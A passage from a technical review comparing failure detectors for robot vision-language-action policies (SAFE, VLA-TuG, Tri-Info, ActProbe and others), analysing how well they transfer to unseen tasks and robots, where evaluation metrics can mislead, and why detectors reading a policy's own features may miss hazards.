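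| Split | VLA-TuG | *SAFE*, LSTM | *SAFE*, MLP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
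| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

These results are much less encouraging than *SAFE*'s. If guessing would score 20%, VLA-TuG loses about half of its lead over chance on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, and between 43 and 60% of it on LIBERO-X. *SAFE*'s MLP lost only about a tenth of its lead in *SAFE*'s own simulated tests. The metrics differ, however, and predicting a failure before it happens is probably harder to transfer than recognising one under way, because an arm that has stopped moving looks much the same in any task, while the approach to a bad grasp may vary.

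Most of VLA-TuG's drop in performance appears even in the split that should be mildest. Its score falls 28 points when individual tasks are withheld from training and 29 when a whole skill is withheld. The head therefore depends heavily on details of the tasks it trained on, even with 175 training tasks and six or seven rollouts of each. Some of this dependence may come from the head having learned which tasks GR00T tends to fail.

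VLA-TuG and *SAFE*'s two heads all do better on new combinations than on new tasks, although the combinations are supposed to be further from the training data. The most likely reason is that the 56 tasks in the new-combinations split happen to be easier to monitor than the 43 in the new-tasks split. All three runs of each split use the same held-out tasks, so the small spread between runs on unseen tasks, about one point for VLA-TuG, doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks.

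The new-skill split is more informative because it covers eight different sets. VLA-TuG scores 39.0 on it and *SAFE*'s LSTM scores 30.1, a difference that Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a 30% improvement. The spread between skills is 7 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for the LSTM. If the eight skills are treated as independent, VLA-TuG's lead is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

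On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, VLA-TuG's 13-point lead over the same LSTM is much less certain, because VLA-TuG's score varies by 21 points between splits. With GR00T on the same tasks, the LSTM scores higher.

With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the Mahalanobis method scores 85.7% on seen tasks, ten points above the next best method, but only 40.2% on unseen ones. On new skills it drops from 71.2% to 15.9%, below what random alarms can reach. An engineer who compared detectors only on familiar tasks would therefore pick one that transfers poorly. Like *SAFE*'s version, the method compares a step's distance from the failed rollouts with its distance from the successful ones. This comparison is precise in a familiar scene, but in an unfamiliar one both distances are large, and the difference between them probably depends more on which old scene the new one resembles than on how the robot is doing.

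On the real arm, VLA-TuG scores 25.8% on unseen tasks, which is close to chance and less than a point above *SAFE*'s LSTM. GR00T had learned all eight tasks from demonstrations, so training the policy on a task is not enough to make a head transfer to it. The test was also hard because the head had only seven tasks to learn from and 57% of the failures were failed grasps, which may give little warning. The scores are noisy too, with a spread of 12 points over 40 splits. Even so, neither paper found good transfer to new tasks on a real robot.

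In Park and colleagues' tests on an xArm 6 robot arm, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy stayed above 90% on unseen tasks. But that metric gives credit for an alarm no matter when it is raised, and each unseen task closely resembled tasks used in training. On VLABench, the same method lost 14 points on unseen tasks.

### Transfer across policies and robots

A head that reads raw features is tied to one policy, because every network arranges its features differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, replace the features with three statistics that should mean the same thing for any policy. They build on two quantities from information theory. Entropy $H$ measures how varied something is, and mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

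$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a), \qquad I(A;A') = H(A') - H(A' \mid A)$$

Suppose a toy robot can only move left or right. If it strictly alternates, its moves have an entropy of 1 bit. Each move determines the next, so the mutual information between consecutive moves is also 1 bit. If it moves at random, the entropy is still 1 bit but the mutual information is 0. If it keeps repeating one move, both are 0.

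Tri-Info computes these statistics over the last 30 steps:

- $H(A_t)$, the variety of the actions
- $I(A_t; A_{t+1})$, how well each action predicts the next
- $I(S_t, S_{t+1}; A_t)$, how much the change from one observation to the next reveals about the action

Here $A$ and $S$ are the policy's internal vectors for the movements and images, rather than the raw movements and images. An autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input) reduces each vector to seven numbers. A separate small recurrent network processes each of the three statistics over time. Each network is trained on the final outcome of the rollout, as in *SAFE*, and the failure score is the average of their outputs.

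Yang and colleagues examined three kinds of failure, with 20 examples of each. When the robot freezes, the entropy collapses. When the arm drifts erratically, the entropy rises above its level in successful rollouts. In a phantom grasp, where the robot carries on as if it were holding an object it never picked up, the third statistic falls. The second statistic falls in all three cases. Each estimate is rough because it comes from 29 consecutive samples in a space of up to 21 dimensions, so Yang and colleagues use only the relative changes.

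The detector was trained on LIBERO and tested on another policy, another robot, or both. The table gives ROC-AUC before the slash and balanced accuracy after it, in per cent. The last column gives results for *SAFE*'s heads run on the same seven-number vectors that Tri-Info uses. The original *SAFE* cannot run on ACT, a small imitation-learning policy, because ACT's features are a different size.

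| Training → test | Tri-Info | *SAFE* | *SAFE*, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy and tasks (mean of three) | 82 / 83 | 91 / 82 | 85 / 79 |
| π0 on LIBERO → π0.5 on LIBERO | 82 / 90 | 64 / 50 | 74 / 81 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO → π0.5 on a real arm, block into cup | 81 / 70 | 61 / 60 | 86 / 53 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO → ACT on a real arm, cup onto plate | 89 / 82 | – | 79 / 58 |

In balanced accuracy, Tri-Info matches the best detectors in familiar settings and is the only one that keeps its accuracy in new ones, as Yang and colleagues conclude. Their conclusion does not hold for ROC-AUC. On that measure, *SAFE* is nine points ahead of Tri-Info in familiar settings, and other detectors beat Tri-Info in both transfers to a real arm. FIPER reached 91% on the block task, and a version of STAC with a recurrent network reached 94% on the cup task.

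The choice of metric matters because some metrics can let a detector use elapsed time to identify failures. Yang and colleagues cut all rollouts to the length of the shortest success before computing ROC-AUC, as *SAFE* does, but they do not describe a cut for balanced accuracy, which they measure at ten points between 10 and 100% of the rollout. If these are fractions of each rollout's own length, the 10% point comes later in a failure that runs to the time limit than in a quick success, so elapsed time helps distinguish the two. On π0's own LIBERO rollouts, Tri-Info has a ROC-AUC of 70% but a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is hard to explain otherwise.

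*SAFE*'s results on compressed features are perhaps the most useful in the table. On the block task the ROC-AUC is 86%, so the scores rank failures above successes quite well on a robot the head never trained on. The balanced accuracy is only 53%, because all the scores have shifted and the threshold from LIBERO no longer separates failures from successes. A threshold set on a few successes from the new robot would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, although Yang and colleagues did not try this.

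Tri-Info also has threshold problems. It was calibrated on the same successful rollouts used to train its networks, and in one test its false-alarm rate was 42% instead of the nominal 10%.

One reason to expect the mutual-information statistics to transfer is that mutual information stays the same when the features are reversibly transformed, for example by rotating or stretching them. The entropy of a continuous quantity can change under such transformations. Doubling all seven numbers adds seven bits of entropy even though the robot is doing the same thing. The ablations fit this explanation. In two of the transfers, entropy alone averaged a balanced accuracy of 60%, barely above guessing, while the mutual information between consecutive actions averaged 77% alone and all three statistics together averaged 87%.

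Before Tri-Info can monitor a new robot, someone has to record attempts on it, but nobody has to label the failures. Yang and colleagues refit the autoencoder for every combination of policy and benchmark, using unlabelled rollouts that included the ones they tested on. Each real-arm transfer covers a single task, with 60 rollouts for the block and 120 for the cup, and the policy had trained on demonstrations of that task. Within each benchmark, Yang and colleagues split the data by rollout rather than by task, so they have no direct counterpart to *SAFE*'s held-out tasks.

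The final experiment replaced the policy's internal vectors with the robot's actions and joint positions, which anyone can record without access to the network. On familiar tasks, balanced accuracy was 88% with either input. In the two transfers tested, it was 87% with the internal vectors and 79% with the actions and joint positions. So the policy's features helped the detector transfer, but on familiar tasks the robot's movements were just as informative, which is the premise of action-based detectors such as ActProbe.

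## Why a detector may miss what the policy misses

A head that transfers poorly may improve with more training tasks or a better threshold. Neither helps if the features lack the necessary information.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the policy computes from its input $x$, and let $h$ be the head. In scene $x_1$ the edge of the table is clear. In scene $x_2$ a glass stands there, in the arm's path. If both scenes produce the same features, then

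$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(\phi(x_1)) = h(\phi(x_2)) \quad \text{for every head } h.$$

If the model's frozen features are the same whether or not a glass is in the scene, a detector that reads only those features cannot detect the glass, regardless of its size, training data or labels. If the policy's actions also depend on the scene only through these features, the arm moves the same way with or without the glass. The detector then fails in the same scenes where the policy cannot avoid the accident.

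Suppose that a policy fails 200 times and that 50 of these failures come from hazards that the features do not register. A perfect head catches the other 150. The remaining 50 look like ordinary successes, so they trigger the alarm as often as successes do. With a false-positive rate of 10%, that adds 5, for a total of 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. In general, if a share $u$ of failures is hidden in this way and the false-positive rate is $f$,

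$$\text{TPR} \le (1-u) + u f, \qquad \text{ROC-AUC} \le 1 - \frac{u}{2}.$$

With $u = 0.25$, the ROC-AUC cannot exceed 87.5%.

The maximum detection rate is a little higher if the hidden hazards occur in recognisable surroundings. Suppose all 50 of these failures, and a fifth of the successes, happen at cluttered tables. A head that cannot tell which cluttered tables have the hazard could still raise the alarm at a random half of them. This would use up the 10% false-alarm allowance but catch 25 of the 50 failures instead of 5.

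### Where the argument stops

The argument requires two scenes to give the head identical features at every step before the alarm. Real features rarely match exactly, but a small head trained on a few hundred rollouts may not learn to distinguish a tiny difference from the variation caused by lighting, arm position and random noise. In practice, the argument also applies when the features are too similar for the head to learn the difference.

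A policy that moves the same way in two scenes may still have different features for them, so a detector may be able to tell the scenes apart. A detector head can also miss something that the policy registers, for example because the head receives only an average of the last layer's vectors, while π0's action expert uses vectors from every backbone layer.

When a robot hits a glass and no alarm comes beforehand, there are at least four possible explanations:

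| Where the information about the glass went | Can a head on these features warn of the collision? |
|---|---|
| The network discarded it before the point where the head reads | No |
| The features contain it, but the policy's actions do not depend on it | Yes, with suitable training |
| The features contain it, but the head never learned to use it | Not until someone retrains or replaces the head |
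| The features register only the broken glass | No, but it can detect the accident afterwards |

Only discarded information makes the detector and the policy blind together. The robot's behaviour alone does not reveal which explanation is correct.

### How training can discard a hazard

In research on uncertainty estimation, feature collapse means that a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. It can happen because training rewards a network only for distinctions that its task requires. One remedy is to make the network keep different inputs apart:

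$$\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert \ge K\, d(x_1, x_2), \qquad K > 0,$$

where $d$ measures how much the inputs differ. The usual losses for training VLAs contain no such requirement.

*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) divides the information in a VLA's features $Z$ into $I(Z; A)$, the information about the expert's action $A$, and $I(Z; X \mid A)$, whatever else the features contain about the input $X$, which the paper treats as noise. Suppose a cup stands on the left or the right with equal probability and, independently, a glass stands at the table's edge half the time. The demonstrators always reach for the cup and ignore the glass. Features that register both objects contain one bit about the action and one bit about the glass, which counts as noise even though the glass is the hazard. Features that were ideal for predicting actions would keep only the first bit. Real training does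 not necessarily remove everything else, and much of what the VLM learned from the web may survive because nothing forces it out.

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses by comparing OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the VLM it was built from. They asked both models whether ordinary photographs contained a cup, a bottle or a knife, and plotted the middle-layer vectors for the object's name with t-SNE. The three objects formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM and overlapping ones in OpenVLA. However, overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of a loss, as *SAFE*'s results with OpenVLA showed.

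The next experiment tested whether the models could recognise symbols. PrismaticVLM had to answer whether a board with a given symbol was in the picture and, if so, where. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the right board, in a set-up that made the carrot easy to grasp. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Symbol on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 |
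| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Arrow | 47 | 26 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 |
| Public information sign | 62 | 24 |

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survives because it is useful for controlling a robot and common in robot data, whereas signs and icons are rare in that data. But one column measures answers in words and the other measures movements, so OpenVLA's features may still distinguish the signs even if its actions do not.

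A linear classifier on frozen features is a more direct test. Kachaev and colleagues used OpenVLA's intermediate visual features to sort photographs into 100 categories. Accuracy was 79.9% before they fine-tuned the model on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and 77.5% afterwards. They call this drop substantial, but it is only 2.4 points. The comparison also excludes any earlier loss, because both versions had already been through large-scale robot training.

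Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that keeps the image vectors in the middle of the backbone close to those of C-RADIOv3, a general image encoder. This raised the classifier's accuracy to 82.1% and improved the robot's success rate in 12 of 13 altered versions of the tasks. Freezing the policy's own image encoder instead reduced success to between 1 and 5%. The extra term worked better on the backbone than on the image encoder, so they infer that most of the damage occurs in the middle and late layers. This evidence is indirect, because the best place to repair the damage may not be where it occurs. If they are right, a head that reads the last layer, like *SAFE*'s, works from more damaged features than one that reads the image encoder's output.

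Robot training can also add information, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with task progress. A VLA's features may therefore be better than the original VLM's for detecting a stalled task and worse for recognising a warning sign.

### Hazards that the policy ignores

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests policies on familiar tasks altered by seven kinds of change. OpenVLA's success rate averaged 15.6% across them, and was only 0.8% when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, reached 69.6%. Newer policies are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5, although new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

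A policy can also succeed without using all of its input. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the original LIBERO tasks largely reflect memorised mappings rather than an understanding of the instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still succeeded in 62.5% of attempts on average. The rate was 96.2% on the Object suite but 5.4% on the Goal suite, where several tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. When the scene alone identifies the task, training does little to make a policy use the instruction.

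These benchmarks measure behaviour, so they cannot show whether the features lack the information or the policy ignores it. Probes can sometimes distinguish the two. In the swapped-fruit test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a middle-layer probe responded to the new instruction although the robot did not.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested safety-relevant choices on a real robot arm. When π0.5 had to choose an object for a blender, it picked a metal fork over a banana in 48% of 50 attempts. They fitted a linear probe on those attempts to identify the chosen object. During new attempts, whenever the probe's output left the range for the banana, they shifted the policy's vectors just far enough to bring it back. The robot then picked the banana in all 50 attempts. With the same method, it chose a glass bowl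 over a plastic one for the oven 100% of the time, up from 48%. When they reworded the prompt instead, the robot chose the banana 40% of the time and the glass bowl 62% of the time.

The features thus contain a direction that controls which object the robot takes. This does not show that the features represent the fork as dangerous, because a person made that judgement when choosing the target. The test also does not show how early a monitor could have predicted the choice, since Buurmeijer and colleagues used the probe for steering. But it suggests that a detector head for this hazard is feasible, even though the policy showed little preference between the two objects.

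Something similar happens in language-model agents. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) compared an agent's chosen action in a grid environment with a linear readout of which action was better. The readout was right and the agent wrong in 34 to 58% of situations, while the opposite happened in less than 2%.

*Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) warns that a probe's readout can be accurate on ordinary rollouts but respond weakly when the physical state is deliberately changed. For example, if the gripper is usually next to the bowl late in a task, a probe can infer the bowl's position from the gripper's. The probe will then be wrong when the bowl has slipped away, which is the kind of failure a monitor should detect. A convincing test has to move the object and keep everything else fixed.

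Named sparse features offer another way to separate perception errors from bad decisions. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their monitor reports that the policy decided to close too early, not that it misjudged the bowl's position. In that case, the features contained the right information and the policy acted against it. If both features are active while the gripper is still far away, the policy has probably misjudged the distance, and a detector that uses the same features may well make the same error. The monitor's written diagnoses were too unreliable to settle individual cases, but the approach could help sort a large collection of failures.

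### What the head never learned

Features can contain information about a hazard that the head has not learned to recognise. The spilled coffee beans may be an example, since logpZO found some sign of them in π0.5's features but the progress probe trained on that task did not. Likewise, CLIP's image features may still contain information about the obstacle even though the collision score failed with a fixed list of captions.

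Outcome labels can even train a head to ignore a hazard, because a falling glass is labeled normal whenever the robot completes the task. Adding labels for harm would help with this problem, but improving the features would not.

However, a head can sometimes detect problems it was not trained on. Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed π0.5's camera images with noise, blur, a colour shift or an obstruction. They trained *SAFE*'s two heads on two of these disturbances and tested them on the other two. The MLP's ROC-AUC was 86% on the familiar disturbances and 89% on the new ones, and the LSTM's was 84% and 86%. The progress probe, which had never trained on a disturbed image, reached 96%. These conditions are favourable because all four disturbances alter the image itself and tend to stall the robot, whereas a glass in the arm's path does neither.

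To test whether a detector misses a hazard because of its head or its features, one can train a larger head on many examples of that hazard. If the larger head detects the hazard in new scenes, the features contain the information, but if it fails, the cause remains unclear because a better head might succeed.

### When the accident makes the hazard visible

The features can capture the consequences of a hazard even when they miss the hazard itself. For example, the policy may have no usable information about a transparent bottle until the arm knocks it over and water spreads across the table. The scene then no longer matches a safe one, so a head can detect the accident even though it could not predict it.

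In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 failures involved hidden hazards. Suppose that 40 of those 50 end in a way that shows up in the features, such as an object on the floor or an arm out of view. A perfect head that may raise the alarm at any time now catches the 150 other failures, these 40, and 10% of the remaining 10, for a total of 191 out of 200, or 95.5%. The same head can catch at most 77.5% in time to prevent them. A detector can therefore have a high ROC-AUC over whole rollouts and still miss many failures until it is too late to prevent them. In *SAFE*'s example, the features entered the failure zone only after the robot had dropped the pot.

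Some failures show no early sign, so a late alarm does not prove that the features left one out. *SAFE*'s annotators marked many failures in two of its set-ups only at the end, because the robot seemed to be on the right track and ran out of time. Whether a grasp holds or slips can also depend on friction that no camera can measure. Attributing a missed prediction to the shared features requires showing that another monitor could have made that prediction from the same images.

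### What other inputs can restore

A head that keeps a history can detect things that no single set of features contains, such as an arm that has not moved for ten seconds. A policy that receives several frames might already provide this history. Liao and Cao (2026) tested this in *Present but Not Remembered* on three frozen policies, including Octo-Small, which receives the current and previous camera frames. They trained probes to recover the previous scene from the vectors for the previous frame. They then trained the probes to recover only the part of that scene that a linear model could not predict from the current frame.

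For Octo-Small, $R^2$ was 0.39 for the whole previous scene and 0.02 for the part specific to the past. $R^2$ for the past-specific part was also close to zero for the other two policies. Even 0.39 is modest, so the probes may have missed information stored in a more complicated form. The previous frame also had little influence on what Octo did. Swapping in vectors from another episode had a significantly larger effect than usual only when the current image was completely black, not when it was partially obstructed or blurred.

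The head therefore needs its own memory, as an LSTM has, or a way to compare queries. Seligmann and colleagues found that comparison helped on a real block-stacking task with π0.5, where disagreement between consecutive action chunks had an area under the precision-recall curve of 95%, against 73% for the distance of the current features from the training data. With X-VLA on a drawer task, though, distance did better, with 90% against 83%. Memory also does not help if no query's features encode the glass, however many queries are stored.

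Earlier layers can restore what later ones discard. Each backbone layer computes its output from the previous layer's vectors alone, so the complete set of vectors can lose information about the scene from one layer to the next but cannot gain any:

$$I(\text{hazard};\, Z_{\ell+1}) \le I(\text{hazard};\, Z_\ell)$$

This concerns what information is present, not how easily a small head can read it. Later layers can make information easier to read, and they can relate the image to the instruction, which the image encoder's output does not yet do.

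Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, compared many layers and models on 1,400 successful and failed rollouts from LIBERO-Goal. They fitted linear probes to a target that is 0 throughout a failed rollout and rises towards 1 as a successful one nears its end:

$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

When 50 steps remain after the current one, the target is about 0.61. The table gives $R^2$ for the best layer of each model.

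| Input to the probe | Seen tasks, new rollouts | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |

On unseen tasks, the best features from OpenVLA and π0.5 came from their image encoders, before the language model. On seen tasks, OpenVLA's seventh language-model layer did best. This fits the idea that early layers transfer better, but the margins between layers may be small. π0's very low result is hard to explain, given how well the other policies did.

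Position readings were a poor predictor by themselves. They also add little to many VLAs, because the features already contain most of what they measure. Buurmeijer and colleagues could read the gripper's position from the features of four policies with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00, including OpenVLA, which receives no position readings. Joint positions are most useful when something hides the arm from the camera, but they contain no information about a glass that the arm has not yet touched.

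### The experiment that would decide it

To test whether sharing the policy's features makes a monitor miss hazards, researchers would need hazards that the policy demonstrably does not react to. They could simulate pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether a glass is in the arm's path, and run the policy in both. A hazard qualifies if the policy's actions differ no more between the two scenes than between repeated runs of the same scene. Liao and Cao similarly subtract the change in action caused by random sampling alone when they measure the effect of past frames.

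The next step is to train identical heads on the same rollouts, with labels for harm instead of task failure. One head would read features from the VLA, one from the original VLM before robot training, and one from an independent encoder such as DINOv2. For a fair comparison, all the heads should get feature vectors of the same length, the same instruction and the same joint positions. Researchers should choose the layers on separate rollouts and withhold some kinds of hazard from training. They should also score only the steps before first contact, so that a head can't do well by recognising broken glass.

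The pattern of results would point to the cause:

| VLA features | Original VLM | Independent encoder | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The VLA's features contain the hazard, and the policy ignores it |
| Poor | Good | Good | Robot training erased it or made it hard to read |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The VLM never represented it well |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The images, the labels or the heads are inadequate |

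No published experiment seems to have all these parts. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they used the same probe and labels for VLAs and independent encoders. The VLAs did slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.55 on unseen tasks compared with 0.51 for DINOv2 and CLIP. Some of that lead may come from choosing the best of many VLA layers. Even so, if DINOv2 captured the causes of many failures that π0.5's features miss, it would probably have scored higher. On these tasks, any good image encoder seems to capture most signs of success and failure, and a detector seems to lose little accuracy by using the policy's features.

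That comparison did not include the original VLMs. *Progress Probes P²* compared π0.5 with one of them, PaliGemma, and its alarm worked somewhat better with π0.5's features, so robot training seems to have helped there too. But both experiments average over ordinary successes and failures. If one failure in a hundred came from a hazard that is not reflected in the policy's features, an otherwise perfect head that missed that hazard every time would still have an ROC-AUC of about 0.995.

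## Signals from outside the policy's features

A monitor can work without the policy's features by comparing the policy's current planned movements with those it planned a moment ago, or by tracking the arm's position readings. Both methods take almost no computation. A monitor can also use a second model with its own image encoder. This is slow, but the second model could detect an object, such as a glass, that the policy's features leave out.

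### Reading the planned movements

π0 plans 50 actions, carries out 25 and then plans again, so two consecutive chunks both cover the 25 actions in between. If the chunks disagree about those actions, the policy has revised its plan. ActProbe, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, measures this disagreement and the size of the commanded movement. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it also works with closed policies.

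Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number carried out before the next query, $D$ the number of values in each action, and $a_{k|t}$ the action planned at time $t$ for time $k$. The temporal consistency error (TCE) and the action chunk magnitude (ACM) are

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-s-1} \lVert a_{k|t-s} - a_{k|t} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} \lVert a_{k|t} \rVert^2}.$$

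Take a toy robot that moves along a line, plans four moves at a time and carries out two.

| Situation | Old plan for the two shared steps | New plan | TCE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reach | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversal | 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Oversized correction | 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Frozen | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth reach for the wrong cup | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

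The last row is identical to the first, so we can't tell from either number that the robot is reaching for the wrong cup. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its outputs don't overlap, and ActProbe instead compares each action with the previous one.

A small LSTM takes in the two numbers and the elapsed time, expressed as a fraction of the time limit. An embedding of the written instruction sets the LSTM's starting state. The network is trained on the final outcome of each rollout and has about 24,000 parameters, compared with 6.6 million for VLA-TuG.

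The table gives the ROC-AUC, in per cent, over the first quarter of each rollout, with seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it. The feature MLP comes from *SAFE*. STAC-Single needs no training and measures only the disagreement between consecutive action chunks.

| Policy and tasks | ActProbe | Feature MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1 / 71.4 | 77.3 / 58.9 | 65.3 / 65.2 |
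| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 76.3 / 73.8 | 80.9 / 67.9 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 / 76.3 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 73.8 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 70.0 / 73.8 | 73.7 / 71.0 | 62.3 / 66.0 |
| Mean | 76.0 / 73.8 | 76.5 / 64.8 | – |

The two trained detectors perform equally well on seen tasks, but ActProbe leads by nine points on unseen ones. STAC-Single also beats the feature MLP on unseen tasks in two of the three tests where it applies, so a good part of the transfer seems to come from the disagreement itself.

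Huang and colleagues attribute the lead to overfitting: a policy's features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small head overfits to the scenes it trained on. This is nearly the opposite of the failure-zone argument in *SAFE*. Their explanation fits the drop from seen to unseen tasks, which is 12 points for the feature MLP and two for ActProbe. It also fits an early experiment in which they added the gripper's position and velocity to ActProbe's inputs. On unseen tasks, this lowered the ROC-AUC from 73 to 63% with OpenVLA and from 73 to 69% with GR00T, but made no difference with π0. The gripper's position partly reveals which task the robot is doing, and a head can overfit to that too.

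However, ActProbe also relies on the instruction. In a test on five categories of RoboCasa tasks with GR00T, its ROC-AUC averaged 77% with the correct instruction, 67% with none and 57% with an instruction from another category. The feature MLP averaged 66%, so ActProbe is barely better without the instruction, and that small advantage comes from one category, closing doors and drawers. The test may exaggerate this dependence if ActProbe was trained with instructions and they were removed only at test time. Even so, the result counts against the paper's claim that two action signals suffice.

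Huang and colleagues also diagrammed the overlap between the failures that ActProbe, the feature MLP and a novelty detector from FIPER caught with π0.5 on RoboCasa. ActProbe caught most of the failures that each of the other two caught, and some that both missed. If that held generally, adding a feature head to ActProbe would catch few additional failures. But the diagram covers only one policy on one benchmark, and a detector that raises more alarms will also catch more of the failures that others catch.

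The real-robot test is weak evidence for ActProbe, which scored lower than a detector that ignores its input could have. A humanoid robot running GR00T made 24 attempts at picking up a pear or a milk carton, and the detectors then processed the recordings, with thresholds set in simulation. A detector was right if it raised an alarm in a failure or raised none in a success. ActProbe was right in 11 attempts, the feature MLP in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. Since every attempt was either a failure or a success, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right at least 12 times.

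### Why another test reversed the ranking

Podolinsky and colleagues retrained ActProbe for their comparison with VLA-TuG and got very different results. The table gives their early-detection area in per cent, with seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it. Random alarms score at most 20%.

| Split | ActProbe | STAC | Feature MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 39.3 / 26.7 | 33.8 / 36.4 | 74.1 / 39.9 |
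| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 32.4 / 30.1 | 24.2 / 17.5 | 62.9 / 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 12.6 / 22.7 | 21.0 / 28.0 | 59.3 / 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 11.9 / 13.9 | 25.6 / 28.7 | 53.7 / 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 20.3 / 13.6 | 24.6 / 21.5 | 56.8 / 23.5 |

The feature MLP does better in every comparison, often by 30 points or more on seen tasks. This comparison could not be made for the real robot arm because the action chunks had not been saved.

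The training labels can't explain the reversal, because both papers used the final outcome as the label for every step when training ActProbe and the feature MLP. The choice of policy probably isn't the main reason either, since ActProbe had its largest lead on GR00T, which appears in both papers, though apparently in different versions.

Tuning may contribute, since the detector that lost in each paper had received little or no tuning. Huang and colleagues ran the feature MLP with its default settings. Podolinsky and colleagues tried 12 settings for the feature MLP and gave it separate averages for each camera and the instruction, but trained ActProbe with the recipe from its public code. Still, tuning is unlikely to account for gaps of 30 to 50 points.

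Both metrics seem to reward early warnings, since failures in the LIBERO-10 data from Podolinsky and colleagues begin about 40% of the way through a rollout on average, and a score from the first quarter mostly comes before that. The more important difference is that the length of the first quarter can depend on the outcome. With a limit of 60 seconds, it ends at 15 seconds for a failure that runs to the limit and at 5 seconds for a success that takes 20. Huang and colleagues don't describe cutting rollouts to equal length, and ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, so elapsed time alone could separate many failures from successes. Over whole rollouts, ActProbe's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks is 88 to 99%, which seems unlikely for two numbers about movement without the elapsed time. The feature heads can also count steps, so the effect may inflate their scores too.

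Counting steps does little to raise the early-detection area. A score that rises with time can even do worse than random alarms, because it is still low when a failure begins and peaks late in successful rollouts. Four of ActProbe's six results on LIBERO-X are between 12 and 14%.

ActProbe's performance also depends on the kind of failure. In 37% of failures on LIBERO-X, the robot acts on the wrong object, which looks like a normal reach in the toy table. ActProbe does better on LIBERO-10, where wrong-object failures are rare or absent. Older policies tend to fail in ways that show in their movements, such as OpenVLA's freezing and shaking.

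Computing both metrics on the same rollouts, with and without the clock, would distinguish between these explanations, but neither paper did so. The test by Podolinsky and colleagues is more relevant for a recent policy that fails smoothly and a user who wants the alarm before the mistake. ActProbe has an advantage when someone replaces the policy, because a head that reads raw features works only with the network it was trained on. When ActProbe was trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5 without changes, it had a ROC-AUC of 58 to 70%, depending on the task category.

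### Combining features and actions

VLA-FAIL, from Seligmann and colleagues, combines the Mahalanobis distance on features with a second check, action chunk consistency, which compares where two consecutive plans place the gripper. If the plans share $n$ actions, with old positions $p'_{k,d}$ and new positions $p_{k,d}$ in each of the three directions $d$, the score is

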